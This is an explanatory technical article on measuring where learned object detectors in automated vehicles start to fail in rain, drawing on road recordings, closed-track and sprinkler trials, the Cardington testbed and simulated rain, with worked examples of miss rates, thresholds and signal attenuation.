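# Finding the performance limits of learned perception with field trials and simulation

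## What a performance limit is, and why one source of evidence is not enough

A learned detector is a trained model that identifies and locates objects in sensor data. Automated vehicles use detectors to find pedestrians, cars and trucks in camera images or in point clouds from a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The vehicle plans its path and speed from the detector's output, so a pedestrian the detector misses does not affect how the vehicle drives.

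Detectors that work well in conditions resembling their training data fail more often in other conditions, such as heavy rain, fog or darkness. A detector's performance limit is the point where those conditions make its failures too frequent. Engineers look for this limit with field trials and simulated tests. A field trial puts real sensors in front of real objects, in natural weather or under sprinklers. A simulated test computes some or all of the sensor data instead of measuring it. Field trials in bad weather are scarce and simulated tests may be wrong, so much of the work in this area uses one to make up for the other.

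### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector outputs a box for each object it recognises, with a class such as "person" or "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most of the raw boxes are junk. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept every box that scored above 0.001, which gave them 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 street images, about 150 per image. A developer therefore sets a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it.

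The two remaining kinds of error are misses and false alarms. A miss is a relevant object that is present but that the detector does not report in time. A false alarm is a reported object that isn't there. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports, and the miss rate is one minus recall.

Suppose a test car meets 1,000 pedestrians. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports 984 of them in time, misses 16, and also reports 20 pedestrians who do not exist. Recall is 98.4% and the miss rate is 1.6%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, misses fall to 9, because seven of the missed pedestrians had boxes scoring between 0.3 and 0.5. But many shadows and signposts also scored in that range, so false alarms rise to 80. Moving the threshold never reduces both misses and false alarms.

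This count uses encounters, where an encounter is one meeting between the system and one relevant object, however many video frames it spans. Counting frames would inflate the evidence. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) points out that consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position.

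A threshold that suits one set of conditions can be badly wrong in another. Taylor and colleagues tuned theirs on clear-day images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Separate night thresholds could bring the miss rate back to 20%, but they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to act on. Between 11 and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest score, so no threshold would have recovered them. This university project still has some experiments to run, but these figures come from finished ones. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a miss leaves no trace while the vehicle is driving, whereas a false alarm makes it brake for no reason, which somebody notices.

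### What disappears in an average

Research papers mostly rate detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and average precision summarises it over the whole range of confidence thresholds. The headline figure then averages the result over object classes. Taylor and colleagues object that this score does not show the miss rate at the threshold actually used. Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on individual classes.

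Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For one detector, YOLO11m, although the average score over four classes rose slightly, from 0.682 in clear weather to 0.688 in fog, the score for people fell from 0.639 to 0.573. A rise in the score for buses, from 0.623 to 0.693, offset that drop, but the fog images contained only 23 buses.

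In rain, the same detector's recall barely changed for cars, from 0.76 to 0.74, but fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for people. This doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector would miss over a whole encounter, because recall was measured on still images and a pedestrian missed in one frame may well be detected in the next. The clear and rainy images also come from two different datasets, so the streets, camera and traffic changed along with the weather, and some unknown part of the drop has nothing to do with rain.

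The last average is the one over conditions. Go back to the 1,000 pedestrians and suppose that the car met 980 of them in dry weather, missing 10, and 20 in heavy rain, missing 6. The dry miss rate is about 1%. The rain miss rate is 30%. The overall figure of 1.6% is correct and nearly useless to anyone about to drive into a storm. In general

overall miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in condition *c*) × (miss rate in condition *c*)

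and a condition with a tiny share can have a terrible rate without showing up in the total. If half the encounters took place in heavy rain, the same detector would miss about 15.5% of pedestrians. Patel and Jung write down the equivalent sum for wrong detections, and add that the mix of conditions in a recording campaign need not match the mix in operation.

### The failure envelope

A useful limit has to refer to conditions. Take a list of measured conditions *x*, say rain rate in millimetres per hour, distance to the object and daylight, and write *m(x)* for the probability that the detector misses the object in an encounter under those conditions. Choose the highest miss rate *L* that is tolerable. The acceptable conditions are then the set

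A(L) = { x : m(x) ≤ L }

and the failure envelope is the edge of that set, the boundary beyond which the miss rate exceeds *L*.

On this definition, "the detector works up to 20 mm/h" is too incomplete to test. It leaves out the limit, *L*. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians at 5 mm/h and 5% at 20 mm/h, its boundary is at 5 mm/h when *L* is 1% and at 20 mm/h when *L* is 5%. The claim also leaves out the type of object, and the figures above for cars and people suggest how much that matters. It doesn't give a distance either, which has a large effect on false detections at least. When Patel and Jung ran a lidar detector on KITTI, another public driving dataset, 34% of the cars it reported within about 35 metres were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away.

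Part of the envelope depends on the car's speed and tyre grip rather than on the network, because the definition of a miss includes the words "in time". A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres each second. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it stops in about 23 metres. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 31 metres. A detector that first reports a pedestrian at 25 metres therefore succeeds on the dry road and misses on the wet one, even though its output is identical. At 30 km/h the wet stopping distance falls to about 13 metres, so the same detection comes in time.

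Reducing all this to one number can also make the limit too strict for some conditions. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving models under increasing sensor noise and sets a separate noise limit for each of six driving scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them.

### What the manufacturer declares, and what sets a failure off

The operational design domain (ODD) is a declaration, unlike a detector's envelope, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it. The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. The 2021 wording, which the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) reproduces, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions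 on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The definition does not prevent a manufacturer from including rain of 30 mm/h in an ODD when the detector's envelope ends at 20 mm/h.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the hazards that follow from such a mismatch, and more broadly hazards that arise without any component breaking. Its central term is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the confusion. The system's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles is classed separately as a performance insufficiency, and it may go unnoticed until a triggering condition occurs.

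Rain is only a "potential" triggering condition until somebody establishes that it can initiate such a reaction, and Patel and Jung label both rain and long distance as "potential". Broken hardware falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between the two standards and finds that some belong to both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense behind it.

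### Real weather and computed weather

Field trials are valuable because they include the real physics, even where nobody understands it. At Cardington in England, the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory pointed a lidar at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 metres away. One day in October 2022 brought a downpour, moderate rain and then fog. In practically the same weather, the strength of the returned signal sometimes rose for one target while it fell for another and stayed flat for the third. An engineer writing a rain simulator from textbook optics would be unlikely to include this effect.

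It is hard to collect enough of the weather that matters. nuScenes has 150 validation scenes of about 20 seconds each, and Patel and Jung found 24 with rain in daylight, or about eight minutes in total. The label gives no rain intensity and does not distinguish falling rain from a road that is still wet. Hsiang and Chen (2023), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, report a similar fault in BDD100K, the source of Mahin and colleagues' clear images, where some wet roads are labelled "rainy". A purpose-built site solves the labelling problem but not the scarcity. Cardington has instruments for measuring drop size and ran for about two years, but it is on flat, low ground, so it never gets the rain that forms over mountains and is unlikely to get much snow. Its surface is grass, so it cannot be used to study wet asphalt.

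Field trials also cannot repeat the same storm. If a detector misses a pedestrian in heavy rain, testers would want to rerun the encounter with half the rain, or none, and see what changes. But outdoors, the light and traffic will have changed too. Hsiang and Chen consider it infeasible to replicate such combinations of conditions on real roads, and risky to test the dangerous ones. Sprinklers make rain easier to repeat, but they only approximate natural rain.

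A simulator can place the same pedestrian at the same spot a thousand times and vary only the rain. This separates the effect of weather from the differences in streets and cameras that confuse comparisons between datasets. But the results are only as good as the models of the sensor, vehicle and weather. Hsiang and Chen, who are building simulated tests, say it is difficult to match a software setting to a real rain rate such as 20 mm/h and to reproduce the drops on a windscreen in front of the camera. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory state that "there will never be a perfect VTE" (virtual test environment).

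Running more simulations cannot reveal or correct the error that comes from unrealistic simulated conditions. Suppose the true miss rate in heavy rain is 5%, but the simulated rain is too mild, so the rate in simulation is 2%. After 10,000 simulated encounters, the estimate will be near 2%, with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. A million encounters reduce the standard error to about 0.014 points, but the estimate is still about 2%. The remaining difference of 3 percentage points from the true rate is the sim-to-real gap. Twenty real encounters in heavy rain avoid this bias but give an imprecise estimate, since they yield one miss on average and have a 36% chance of yielding none. Simulated rain can also contain artefacts that make the detector fail where real rain would not. An engineer who looks only at the simulation cannot tell whether its miss rate is too low or too high.

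### Three questions that need different tests

How an engineer should use a few real tests and many simulated ones depends on what they want to know. The question "How safe is it in rain?" can mean at least three things.

A performance limit can mean the detector's overall failure rate. Calculating this rate requires the weighted sum given earlier, so it takes weather and traffic records as well as test results. The rate changes if the vehicle moves from a dry city to a wet one, even if the detector stays the same.

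A performance limit can mean the boundary of the operating envelope, where the detector starts to fail. How often each condition occurs doesn't matter for locating this boundary. The most useful tests are close to where the boundary is suspected to be. For example, a run in 2 mm/h rain gives almost no information about whether the limit is 18 or 25 mm/h.

Performance limits can also mean the distinct failures a system has. A detector may miss a pedestrian under an umbrella, a person hidden by a drop on the windscreen, and a person in dark clothes against a shiny road. These are separate defects, and each probably needs its own fix. One reproducible example is enough to show that a defect exists, however rare it is.

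*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) lists three tasks for testing a system from the outside: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Locating a boundary is not among them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the third task also accomplishes the other two, because estimating the probability produces a distribution of failures from which the most likely is easy to pick out. That is fair for these three tasks but less convincing for finding distinct failures, since a sample drawn in proportion to likelihood will consist mostly of the most common kind. Searching directly for failures can also miss distinct ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance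 Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, so a long list of failures from such a search may be one defect found many times.

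## What field trials show about detectors in rain

Rain can make a detector miss a pedestrian in several ways. Falling drops weaken the signal on its way to the sensor and send back echoes. Water gathers on the windscreen or the sensor's cover, and a wet road reflects differently from a dry one. The detector then receives data unlike its training data. No field trial captures all these effects well. Some keep the road dry, some have no moving car, and many don't measure the rain. These gaps probably explain much of why published results range from almost no effect to a collision in one run out of three.

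### What rain does to the signal

A camera collects light that crosses the rain once. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, describe the effect with Koschmieder's model, an old formula for visibility:

observed light = e^(−αd) × light from the object + (1 − e^(−αd)) × ambient light

Here *d* is the distance to the object and α is the extinction coefficient, which measures how much light the drops scatter or absorb per metre. As the distance grows, less light from the object arrives and more stray light replaces it, so the object fades into its surroundings.

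A lidar pulse crosses the rain twice, on the way out and on the way back. In uniform rain, the power that returns from a target at distance *r* is proportional to

(β / r²) × e^(−2αr)

where β is the reflectivity of the target. Radar follows a similar law, with 1/r⁴ in place of 1/r². It has its own extinction coefficient, because its wavelength of about 4 mm is close to the size of a raindrop.

The extinction coefficient depends on the drop-size distribution, which is how many drops of each diameter a volume of air contains. J. S. Marshall and W. M. Palmer published the usual approximation in 1948:

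N(D) = 8,000 × e^(−ΛD), where Λ = 4.1 × R^(−0.21)

*N(D)* is the number of drops per cubic metre for each millimetre of diameter, *D* is the diameter in millimetres and *R* is the rain rate in mm/h. Heavier rain has a smaller Λ, and so a larger proportion of big drops.

These formulas are enough to estimate a loss. At 25 mm/h, Λ is about 2.09. A raindrop is far larger than the wavelength of lidar light, and such a drop removes light from about twice its own cross-section. Adding this up over all drop sizes gives

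α = π × 8,000 / Λ³ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0028 per metre

For a lidar target at 50 metres in 25 mm/h of rain, 2αr is 0.28, and e^(−0.28) is about 0.76. The lidar loses about 24% of its returning signal, roughly what it would lose in dry air if the target moved from 50 to 57 metres. At 100 mm/h the loss is about 48%. A camera viewing the same target in 25 mm/h of rain receives about 87% of the light, because that light crosses the rain only once. The real losses may be somewhat smaller, since some of the scattered light continues almost straight ahead and reaches the sensor.

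Losses of this size matter for a faint target at long range, but they are unlikely to explain why a car runs into a stationary vehicle. Rain has other effects that can be worse. In Grant (2022), *Seeing in the rain*, Valentina Donzella, who studies lidar in rain at the University of Warwick, explains that a beam can bounce off a drop and make the lidar register an object where there is only water. Drops close to the sensor are most likely to cause this, because the 1/r² term in the lidar formula means that near reflectors return stronger echoes. In a radar, all the drops in the beam send back energy together. In Li and colleagues' formula, the ratio of the target's echo to the rain's falls with the square of the distance, so a distant pedestrian is more easily lost in the rain's echo than a near one.

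Water on the equipment affects the sensors behind it. A drop on the windscreen blocks or bends the light from one part of the scene until a wiper removes it, and the wiper briefly covers the camera's view. A film of water on a radar's plastic cover weakens the signal on its way out and back. Wet surfaces also reflect the radar signal, so echoes from a target arrive by way of the road as well as directly.

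The last step is the detector's response, which is hard to predict from how bad the data looks. Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, cite a benchmark in which almost every program for removing rain from images made detection worse, even though the best of them produce images that look excellent to people. They also point out that pedestrians put up hoods and umbrellas in rain, so a detector may fail on someone whom the camera shows clearly.

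### Recordings from ordinary roads

Recordings of everyday driving are the cheapest field evidence. They show real rain, streets and pedestrians, but researchers don't control any of these, and usually nobody measured the rain.

Brophy and colleagues ran seven detectors on daytime images from BDD100K, 2,903 labelled rainy and 27,365 not. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and the group did not adapt them to driving or rain. The group found no systematic loss of performance in rain. One detector's average precision fell from 0.39 to 0.38, while another's rose from 0.311 to 0.313. Every detector had a lower false negative rate in rain.

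In rain, recall improved by about 2% for objects of medium size in the image but fell by about 6% for large ones. For large objects, the average precision of one detector, RTMDet, dropped from 0.512 to 0.448. This drop matters because objects that look large are usually near, and a car has the least time to avoid those. Brophy and colleagues speculate that rain blurs the background more than the objects, which would help medium-sized objects stand out, and that large objects are more exposed to drops on the windscreen.

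These averages can hide a large drop in recall in heavy rain because, as the group stresses, the label "rainy" covers both drizzle and downpours. If one rainy image in twenty shows a downpour, and recall drops by 20 percentage points in those images, the average over all rainy images drops by only one point. A change that small is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between rainy and dry days. BDD100K also has no matched pairs of images showing the same street with and without rain.

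This result seems to conflict with that of Mahin and colleagues, who found that recall for people fell sharply in rain. But their comparison mixed two datasets, whereas Brophy and colleagues took both kinds of image from one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rain. The Galway scores also average over cars, traffic lights and people, so they could hide a drop in performance on pedestrians.

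Road recordings can be more informative when sorted by how the weather affected the sensor. *RAF* (2026) does this for K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings in several kinds of weather, because the dataset's weather labels don't show how badly the camera image was degraded. Of the 58 sequences, 21 have a completely clear camera image and 28 have a partly covered one. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog covers the image so completely that no object is visible, so no camera detector could succeed. This sorting describes the detector's input much better than the word "rain" does, but it doesn't connect the failure to any weather that a forecaster or a rain gauge could report.

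### Whole cars on closed tracks

On a closed track, testers can choose and repeat the target, speed and manoeuvre. Most such tests use complete cars and record how the car behaved, and the detector is only one of several possible causes of that behaviour.

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) studied five commercial car models at a test track in Ohio, during one week in March 2018 and another in January 2019. All five used cameras and radar to steer and brake by themselves under the driver's constant supervision. According to USDOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), wet pavement was a minor problem, and in the vast majority of runs the cars still found the lane lines. Falling rain caused some cars to brake, sometimes very hard, as if the rain were an object, and others to lose track of the vehicle ahead and speed up. The cars typically corrected themselves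 shortly afterwards.

The same weather produced both a false alarm and a miss, so a single confidence threshold could not have fixed the problem for all five models. The published summary doesn't give error rates or rain rates, so it shows that these failures happen but not how heavy the rain must be before they do. Cars have also changed a good deal since 2019.

*Rained Out* reports tests that AAA, the American motorists' association, ran in autumn 2021. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary vehicle in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and in 33% at 56 km/h. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs; Grant gives the speed for these runs as 72 km/h. None of the cars warned the driver that its performance had suffered. A windscreen dirtied with insects and mud made little difference.

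The artificial rain in these tests came from a nozzle above the windscreen. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International explains that the water never reached the pavement or the tyres. The tests therefore did not measure the effects of wet grip, reflections from the road or rain between the car and its target. This narrow design makes the result easier to interpret, because water on the glass in front of the camera was enough to cause failures even when the road was dry and most of the air between the car and its target was clear.

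The rise in the collision rate from 17% to 33% may be due to braking distance alone, which roughly doubles between 40 and 56 km/h. A detector that recognises the target equally late at both speeds would cause more collisions at the higher speed. AAA counted collisions, not detections, so the 33% is not a detector's miss rate.

### Rain from sprinklers

Sprinkler facilities let testers turn rain on and off without changing the scene. Digitrans runs one at St. Valentin in Austria. *The Rain Test Domain* (Feichtinger, 2025) describes its wetted area as a lane 100 metres long and 6 metres wide. The operators measure drop size, the amount of water that falls and how evenly it falls.

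Li and colleagues drove a car with a camera, a radar and a 16-beam lidar through this rain at 25 and 100 mm/h. They ran seven traffic manoeuvres, such as following another car or having one cut in ahead, at two speeds with three repeats each, for 42 runs in each weather condition. They also tested dry and wet roads by day, and a dry road and moderate rain at night under artificial light. They obtained 278 valid runs in total. They compared each sensor's estimate of the other cars' sideways position with the true position from a separate reference system on the roof.

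The lidar was the most sensitive to rain. By day its average error rose from 1.5 cm on a dry road to 4.6 cm in moderate rain and 7.3 cm in heavy rain, and the number of extreme errors rose from 115 to 288. The radar measured sideways position poorly in every condition, with average errors between 44 and 55 cm, but rain hardly changed them. The camera's largest average error, 11.1 cm, came on a wet road with no rain falling. Li and colleagues attribute this to reflections and glare from standing water. With its wipers on, the camera had an error of 1.9 cm in dry conditions, 1.0 cm in moderate rain and 3.0 cm in heavy rain.

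The camera probably did not improve in moderate rain, because the difference between 1.9 and 1.0 cm is smaller than the reference system's own sideways accuracy of 2.8 cm. A bigger limitation is that position error can be measured only for objects the sensor reports, so a car the lidar missed altogether would not raise its average error. The trial had no pedestrians, and all the rain measurements were made within the rain plant, which left about 80 metres for testing. The trial therefore shows which sensors rain disturbs at short range, but not how often they miss objects.

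In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a sprinkler track in Virginia. They drove towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian and collected 1,231 images at distances from 4 to 250 metres. They scored each detector by multiplying its confidence by the overlap between its box and the true outline of the object. They found the greatest distance at which this score stayed above a chosen value with a chosen probability, and averaged that distance over many choices of value and probability. The table gives their results for the red car, in metres.

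| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

In daylight, the same rain shortened Deformable DETR's detection distance by 45% and Grounding DINO's by only 7%. The detector with the longest range in clear weather ranked third in rain. A rain limit measured for one detector therefore does not necessarily apply to another, even with the same camera on the same track. All five detectors date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers used them without further training, so the distances are probably a poor guide to a current production system.

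The night results are even worse, but the researchers recorded no clear night for comparison, so Deformable DETR's fall from 57 to 4 metres may come mostly from darkness. The plastic poncho that protected the dummy from the water also created a bright "halo" that made the dummy easier to see. Jiang and colleagues kept the poncho on in dry runs too, which makes the comparison between wet and dry runs fair, but their distances for this dummy may not hold for a person in a dark coat.

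Jiang and colleagues give the rain rate as 64 mm/h in their main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement. Without knowing which is right, readers can't match these distances to a rain rate, but they can still compare the detectors.

Even a clearly stated rain rate may be wrong if it comes from the sprinkler's settings. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA, an outdoor test track in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a French rain and fog chamber, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h. The error also varies across the area under the sprinklers. Xia and colleagues took measurements at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area of their own rain field. With the setting unchanged, the rain along one path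 was equivalent to real rain of about 11.5 mm/h, and along another to about 8.3 mm/h.

This may explain why sprinkler trials of lidar contradict each other. In one that Xia and colleagues review, the number of laser points returning from the target fell steadily as the rain increased to 50 mm/h. In another, rain between 20 and 40 mm/h weakened the echoes but hardly changed their number. In a third, the number fell and then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers had changed the nozzles between settings, and they attribute the recovery to the different drops and spray pattern.

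Drop speed may add to the problem. Large drops must fall more than ten metres to reach their natural speed. If a sprinkler releases them lower down, they fall more slowly, so the same rain rate puts more drops in the lidar's path at any moment. Newer trials therefore measure more than the rain rate. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), recorded at CARISSMA with radar, two cameras and two kinds of lidar, also measured drop sizes and wind, and compared the drops with real rain and with the Marshall–Palmer formula.

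### Natural rain at Cardington

A fixed testbed in natural weather avoids the problems of artificial drops. At Cardington, the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory kept sensors and targets in place, so only the weather changed, and researchers knew how much rain fell and how large the drops were. But the site has no traffic, and the published results cover signal strength, not detector output, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them. They do show how much a sensor's response can vary at a constant rain rate.

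The researchers took drop-size distributions from Cardington and from a network of 14 instruments across the UK. From each one they calculated the rain rate and the two-way loss of a radar signal at 77 GHz, the frequency that car radars commonly use. Losses at the same rain rate varied very widely around the curve that the Marshall–Palmer formula predicts, so rain rate alone does not determine the loss. Because the losses were calculated from theory, with the drops treated as spheres, the spread comes entirely from differences in drop size.

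A simplified case shows how much drop size can affect lidar. If rain of 25 mm/h consisted only of drops 1 mm across, which fall at about 4 m/s, a cubic metre of air would contain about 3,300 of them, and a lidar would lose about 40% of its signal from a target at 50 metres. If the drops were all 3 mm across, falling at about 8 m/s, there would be only about 60 per cubic metre, and the loss would be about 8%. At the same rain rate, small drops block more light because they have more surface for their volume and stay in the air longer. Radar loss depends on drop size in a different way, so a shower that is bad for lidar need not be equally bad for radar, though the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory expect some correlation between the two.

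None of the points from Cardington lies above the Marshall–Palmer curve, but some from the wider network do. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the points above the curve come from rain that forms over mountains, which Cardington never gets. If so, a radar limit based only on Cardington would be too optimistic for hilly country, even if every measurement were accurate.

In the other set of results, from 20 October 2022, the signals from the three lidar targets did not all change in the same direction. According to the attenuation law, uniform rain of 25 mm/h should reduce the signal by about 9% at 16 metres, 26% at 53 metres and 32% at 69 metres. Loss along the path can only weaken a signal, so something at the surfaces of the lidar or the targets must have had a stronger effect than the rain in between.

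The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory point to very small differences in the angle between lidar and target, combined with water on either surface. At about five in the afternoon the signal dropped, probably because the equipment was cooling and moisture had condensed on it. A rain gauge would not have registered this condensation. The results show that the same weather does not always have the same effect on the same kind of target. They come from a single day and were chosen because they are striking, so they don't show how often the effect differs.

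### Why rain rate cannot fix a sharp boundary

Suppose a lidar detector starts to miss a target at 50 metres once rain removes more than 24% of the signal. In rain with the Marshall–Palmer mix of drop sizes, that happens at 25 mm/h. With only 1 mm drops, it would happen at about 13 mm/h, and with only 3 mm drops, at about 80 mm/h. Real showers contain a mixture of sizes, so the rain rate at which this happens varies less, but it still varies. This example also leaves out water on the lidar's cover and everything else that disturbed the signals at Cardington.

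If a failure envelope measures rain only by its rate, the miss rate at each rain rate is an average over all the kinds of rain that occur at that rate. For example, at 20 mm/h a detector might miss 1% of pedestrians in large-drop rain and 9% in small-drop rain. Where the two are equally common, its miss rate at 20 mm/h is 5%, which just meets a limit of 5%. Where small-drop rain makes up three quarters of the total, its miss rate is 7% and it fails. A boundary can be located without knowing how often each condition occurs, but only if the list of conditions includes everything that matters to the detector.

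The averaging period causes a similar difficulty. An hour with 25 mm of rain may have steady rain throughout, or 15 minutes at 100 mm/h followed by 45 dry minutes. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory note that current standards therefore require every stated rain rate to include the period and area it refers to. Short averages are more informative because a detector responds to the drops in front of it at that moment. The Cardington results use one-minute averages.

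Adding drop size to the list of conditions would make the boundary sharper, and a testbed with the right instruments can measure drop size. But a car on the road has to know whether it is inside its limits, and a limit based on drop size is of little use to a car that can't measure it. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory accept a shorter list of conditions that vehicles can measure, and treat the position of the boundary as uncertain. That uncertainty affects how far inside the boundary an operating limit has to be.

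## How rain is simulated and used to test a detector

Testers can simulate rain by adding computed rain to clear-weather recordings, rendering a whole artificial street, or using neural networks to rebuild or invent a street from driving data. Each method leaves out some effects of rain, and these omissions can matter more than how realistic the drops look.

### Rain added to clear recordings

The cheapest method starts with a photograph taken in dry weather, on which people have already marked the cars and pedestrians. Software then adds rain to the image. The marks stay valid because nothing has moved, so the tester can compare the detector's output on the same scene with and without rain.

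*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) was the first paper to add rain to photographs at a chosen rate in mm/h. The software needs the photograph, the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and the rain rate. It treats distant and near drops separately.

Distant drops are too small to see one by one. At 50 mm/h, only about 1.2% of the drops cover a pixel or more, and the rest act together like thin fog. The share of light that arrives from an object *d* kilometres away is

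e^(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d)

where *R* is the rain rate, and stray light replaces what is lost, as in Koschmieder's model. At 25 mm/h this amounts to an extinction coefficient of 0.0027 per metre, almost the same as the 0.0028 that follows from the Marshall–Palmer drop sizes.

Drops near the camera appear as streaks. A particle simulator calculates the path of every drop of at least 1 mm while the shutter is open, allowing for the speed of the car. For each drop, the software picks one of 200 streak images from a library, warps it to fit the path and sets its brightness. The brightness is hard to get right because a raindrop gathers light from 165 degrees, a wider view than the camera's, so the software has to estimate the surroundings from the photograph. The software then blurs the streaks that are out of focus, blends all the streaks into the picture and restores the original average brightness,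 as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Halder and colleagues added simulated rain at seven rates from 1 to 200 mm/h, and fog at seven densities, to images from two public datasets. They then ran 12 algorithms on the altered images. Six were detectors, tested on 7,480 KITTI images, and the other six were segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person.

In rain at 200 mm/h, every detector scored at least 12% below its clear-weather level, and three of them lost 25 to 30%. Scores fell steadily as fog thickened, but in rain they changed irregularly from one rate to the next, an effect that Halder and colleagues call "chaotic" but don't explain for the detectors. A badly placed streak could spoil a single image, but such effects should mostly average out over thousands of images. Because the scores change irregularly, a tester who has scores for 25 and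 100 mm/h cannot safely interpolate between them to estimate the score for 50 mm/h.

Segmentation performance fell more, by almost 60% in the strongest rain. The ESPNet network was among the best three in clear weather but came last at 200 mm/h, where its score was 85% lower. As in the Virginia sprinkler trial, the ranking in rain differed from the ranking in clear weather.

The rendering leaves out wet surfaces, splashes and drops on the windscreen. These omissions are serious because water on the windscreen was enough to cause failures in AAA's tests, and a wet road alone disturbed the camera in the Austrian trial. An image labelled "100 mm/h" from this software still shows a dry road and pedestrians in dry-weather clothes, seen through clean glass. A miss rate measured on such images could easily be too low.

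Software can add simulated rain to a lidar recording in much the same way. It weakens each echo by the two-way loss e^(−2αr), deletes points whose echoes are too weak to register, and adds false points near the sensor to represent echoes from drops. For example, if a target at 50 metres returns an echo 1.2 times as strong as the minimum the lidar can register, its point remains at 10 mm/h but disappears at 25 mm/h, assuming Marshall–Palmer drop sizes. This calculation leaves out surface effects like those at Cardington, such as water on the lidar's cover or on the target.

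### Streets built in software

A recording limits the tester to what happened in front of the camera. To place a pedestrian behind a parked van, for example, the tester needs a fully simulated scene. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, builds scenes from three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people, with their surface materials and lighting. A graphics engine then computes what each sensor would record. Because the simulator sets the exact position of every object, nobody has to label the images by hand.

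Kim, Jeon and Lim (2023), in *Challenges of YOLO-Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain*, drove a virtual car through a CARLA town for 20 seconds and cut the video into 200 frames. They didn't use CARLA's own rain. They sprayed drops onto the finished frames according to a formula from an earlier experiment:

rain rate = 0.03 × number of drops in the image + 3.88

The test used ten rainy copies of the video, from 10 to 100 mm/h, and three detectors that had not been trained on rain or on CARLA. YOLOv7x's average precision for cars fell 31%, from 0.669 in dry weather to 0.460 at 100 mm/h. The other two detectors lost 31% and 34%. For people, the losses ranged from 30% to 42%. The heavy rain caused false alarms as well as misses, with the detector reporting raindrops as people in some frames.

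The decline was gradual, unlike the one Halder and colleagues found, but the rain rates are doubtful. The formula is based on real rain at only four rates, between 10 and 30 mm/h, and is extrapolated above that. It gives about 200 drops at 10 mm/h and 3,200 at 100 mm/h, a sixteenfold increase. In the Marshall–Palmer distribution, the number of drops larger than 1 mm rises only about fourfold over the same range, because much of the extra water falls as bigger drops. The images of the heaviest rain may therefore contain far too many streaks.

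The choice of scene also made a large difference. In dry weather, the three detectors scored on average 0.152 lower for cars in CARLA than on KITTI's real images, and 0.183 higher for people. Compared with dry weather, rain of 100 mm/h lowered their scores by about 0.21 for cars and 0.28 for people. Swapping real streets for virtual ones therefore changed the scores by about two thirds as much as the rain did, which makes it hard to agree with Kim and colleagues that the match with KITTI is good enough to rely on. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 350 labelled appearances of people come from eight figures on one drive, which makes eight encounters at most. The scores for motorcycles, which fell almost to zero, come from ten appearances of a single motorcycle.

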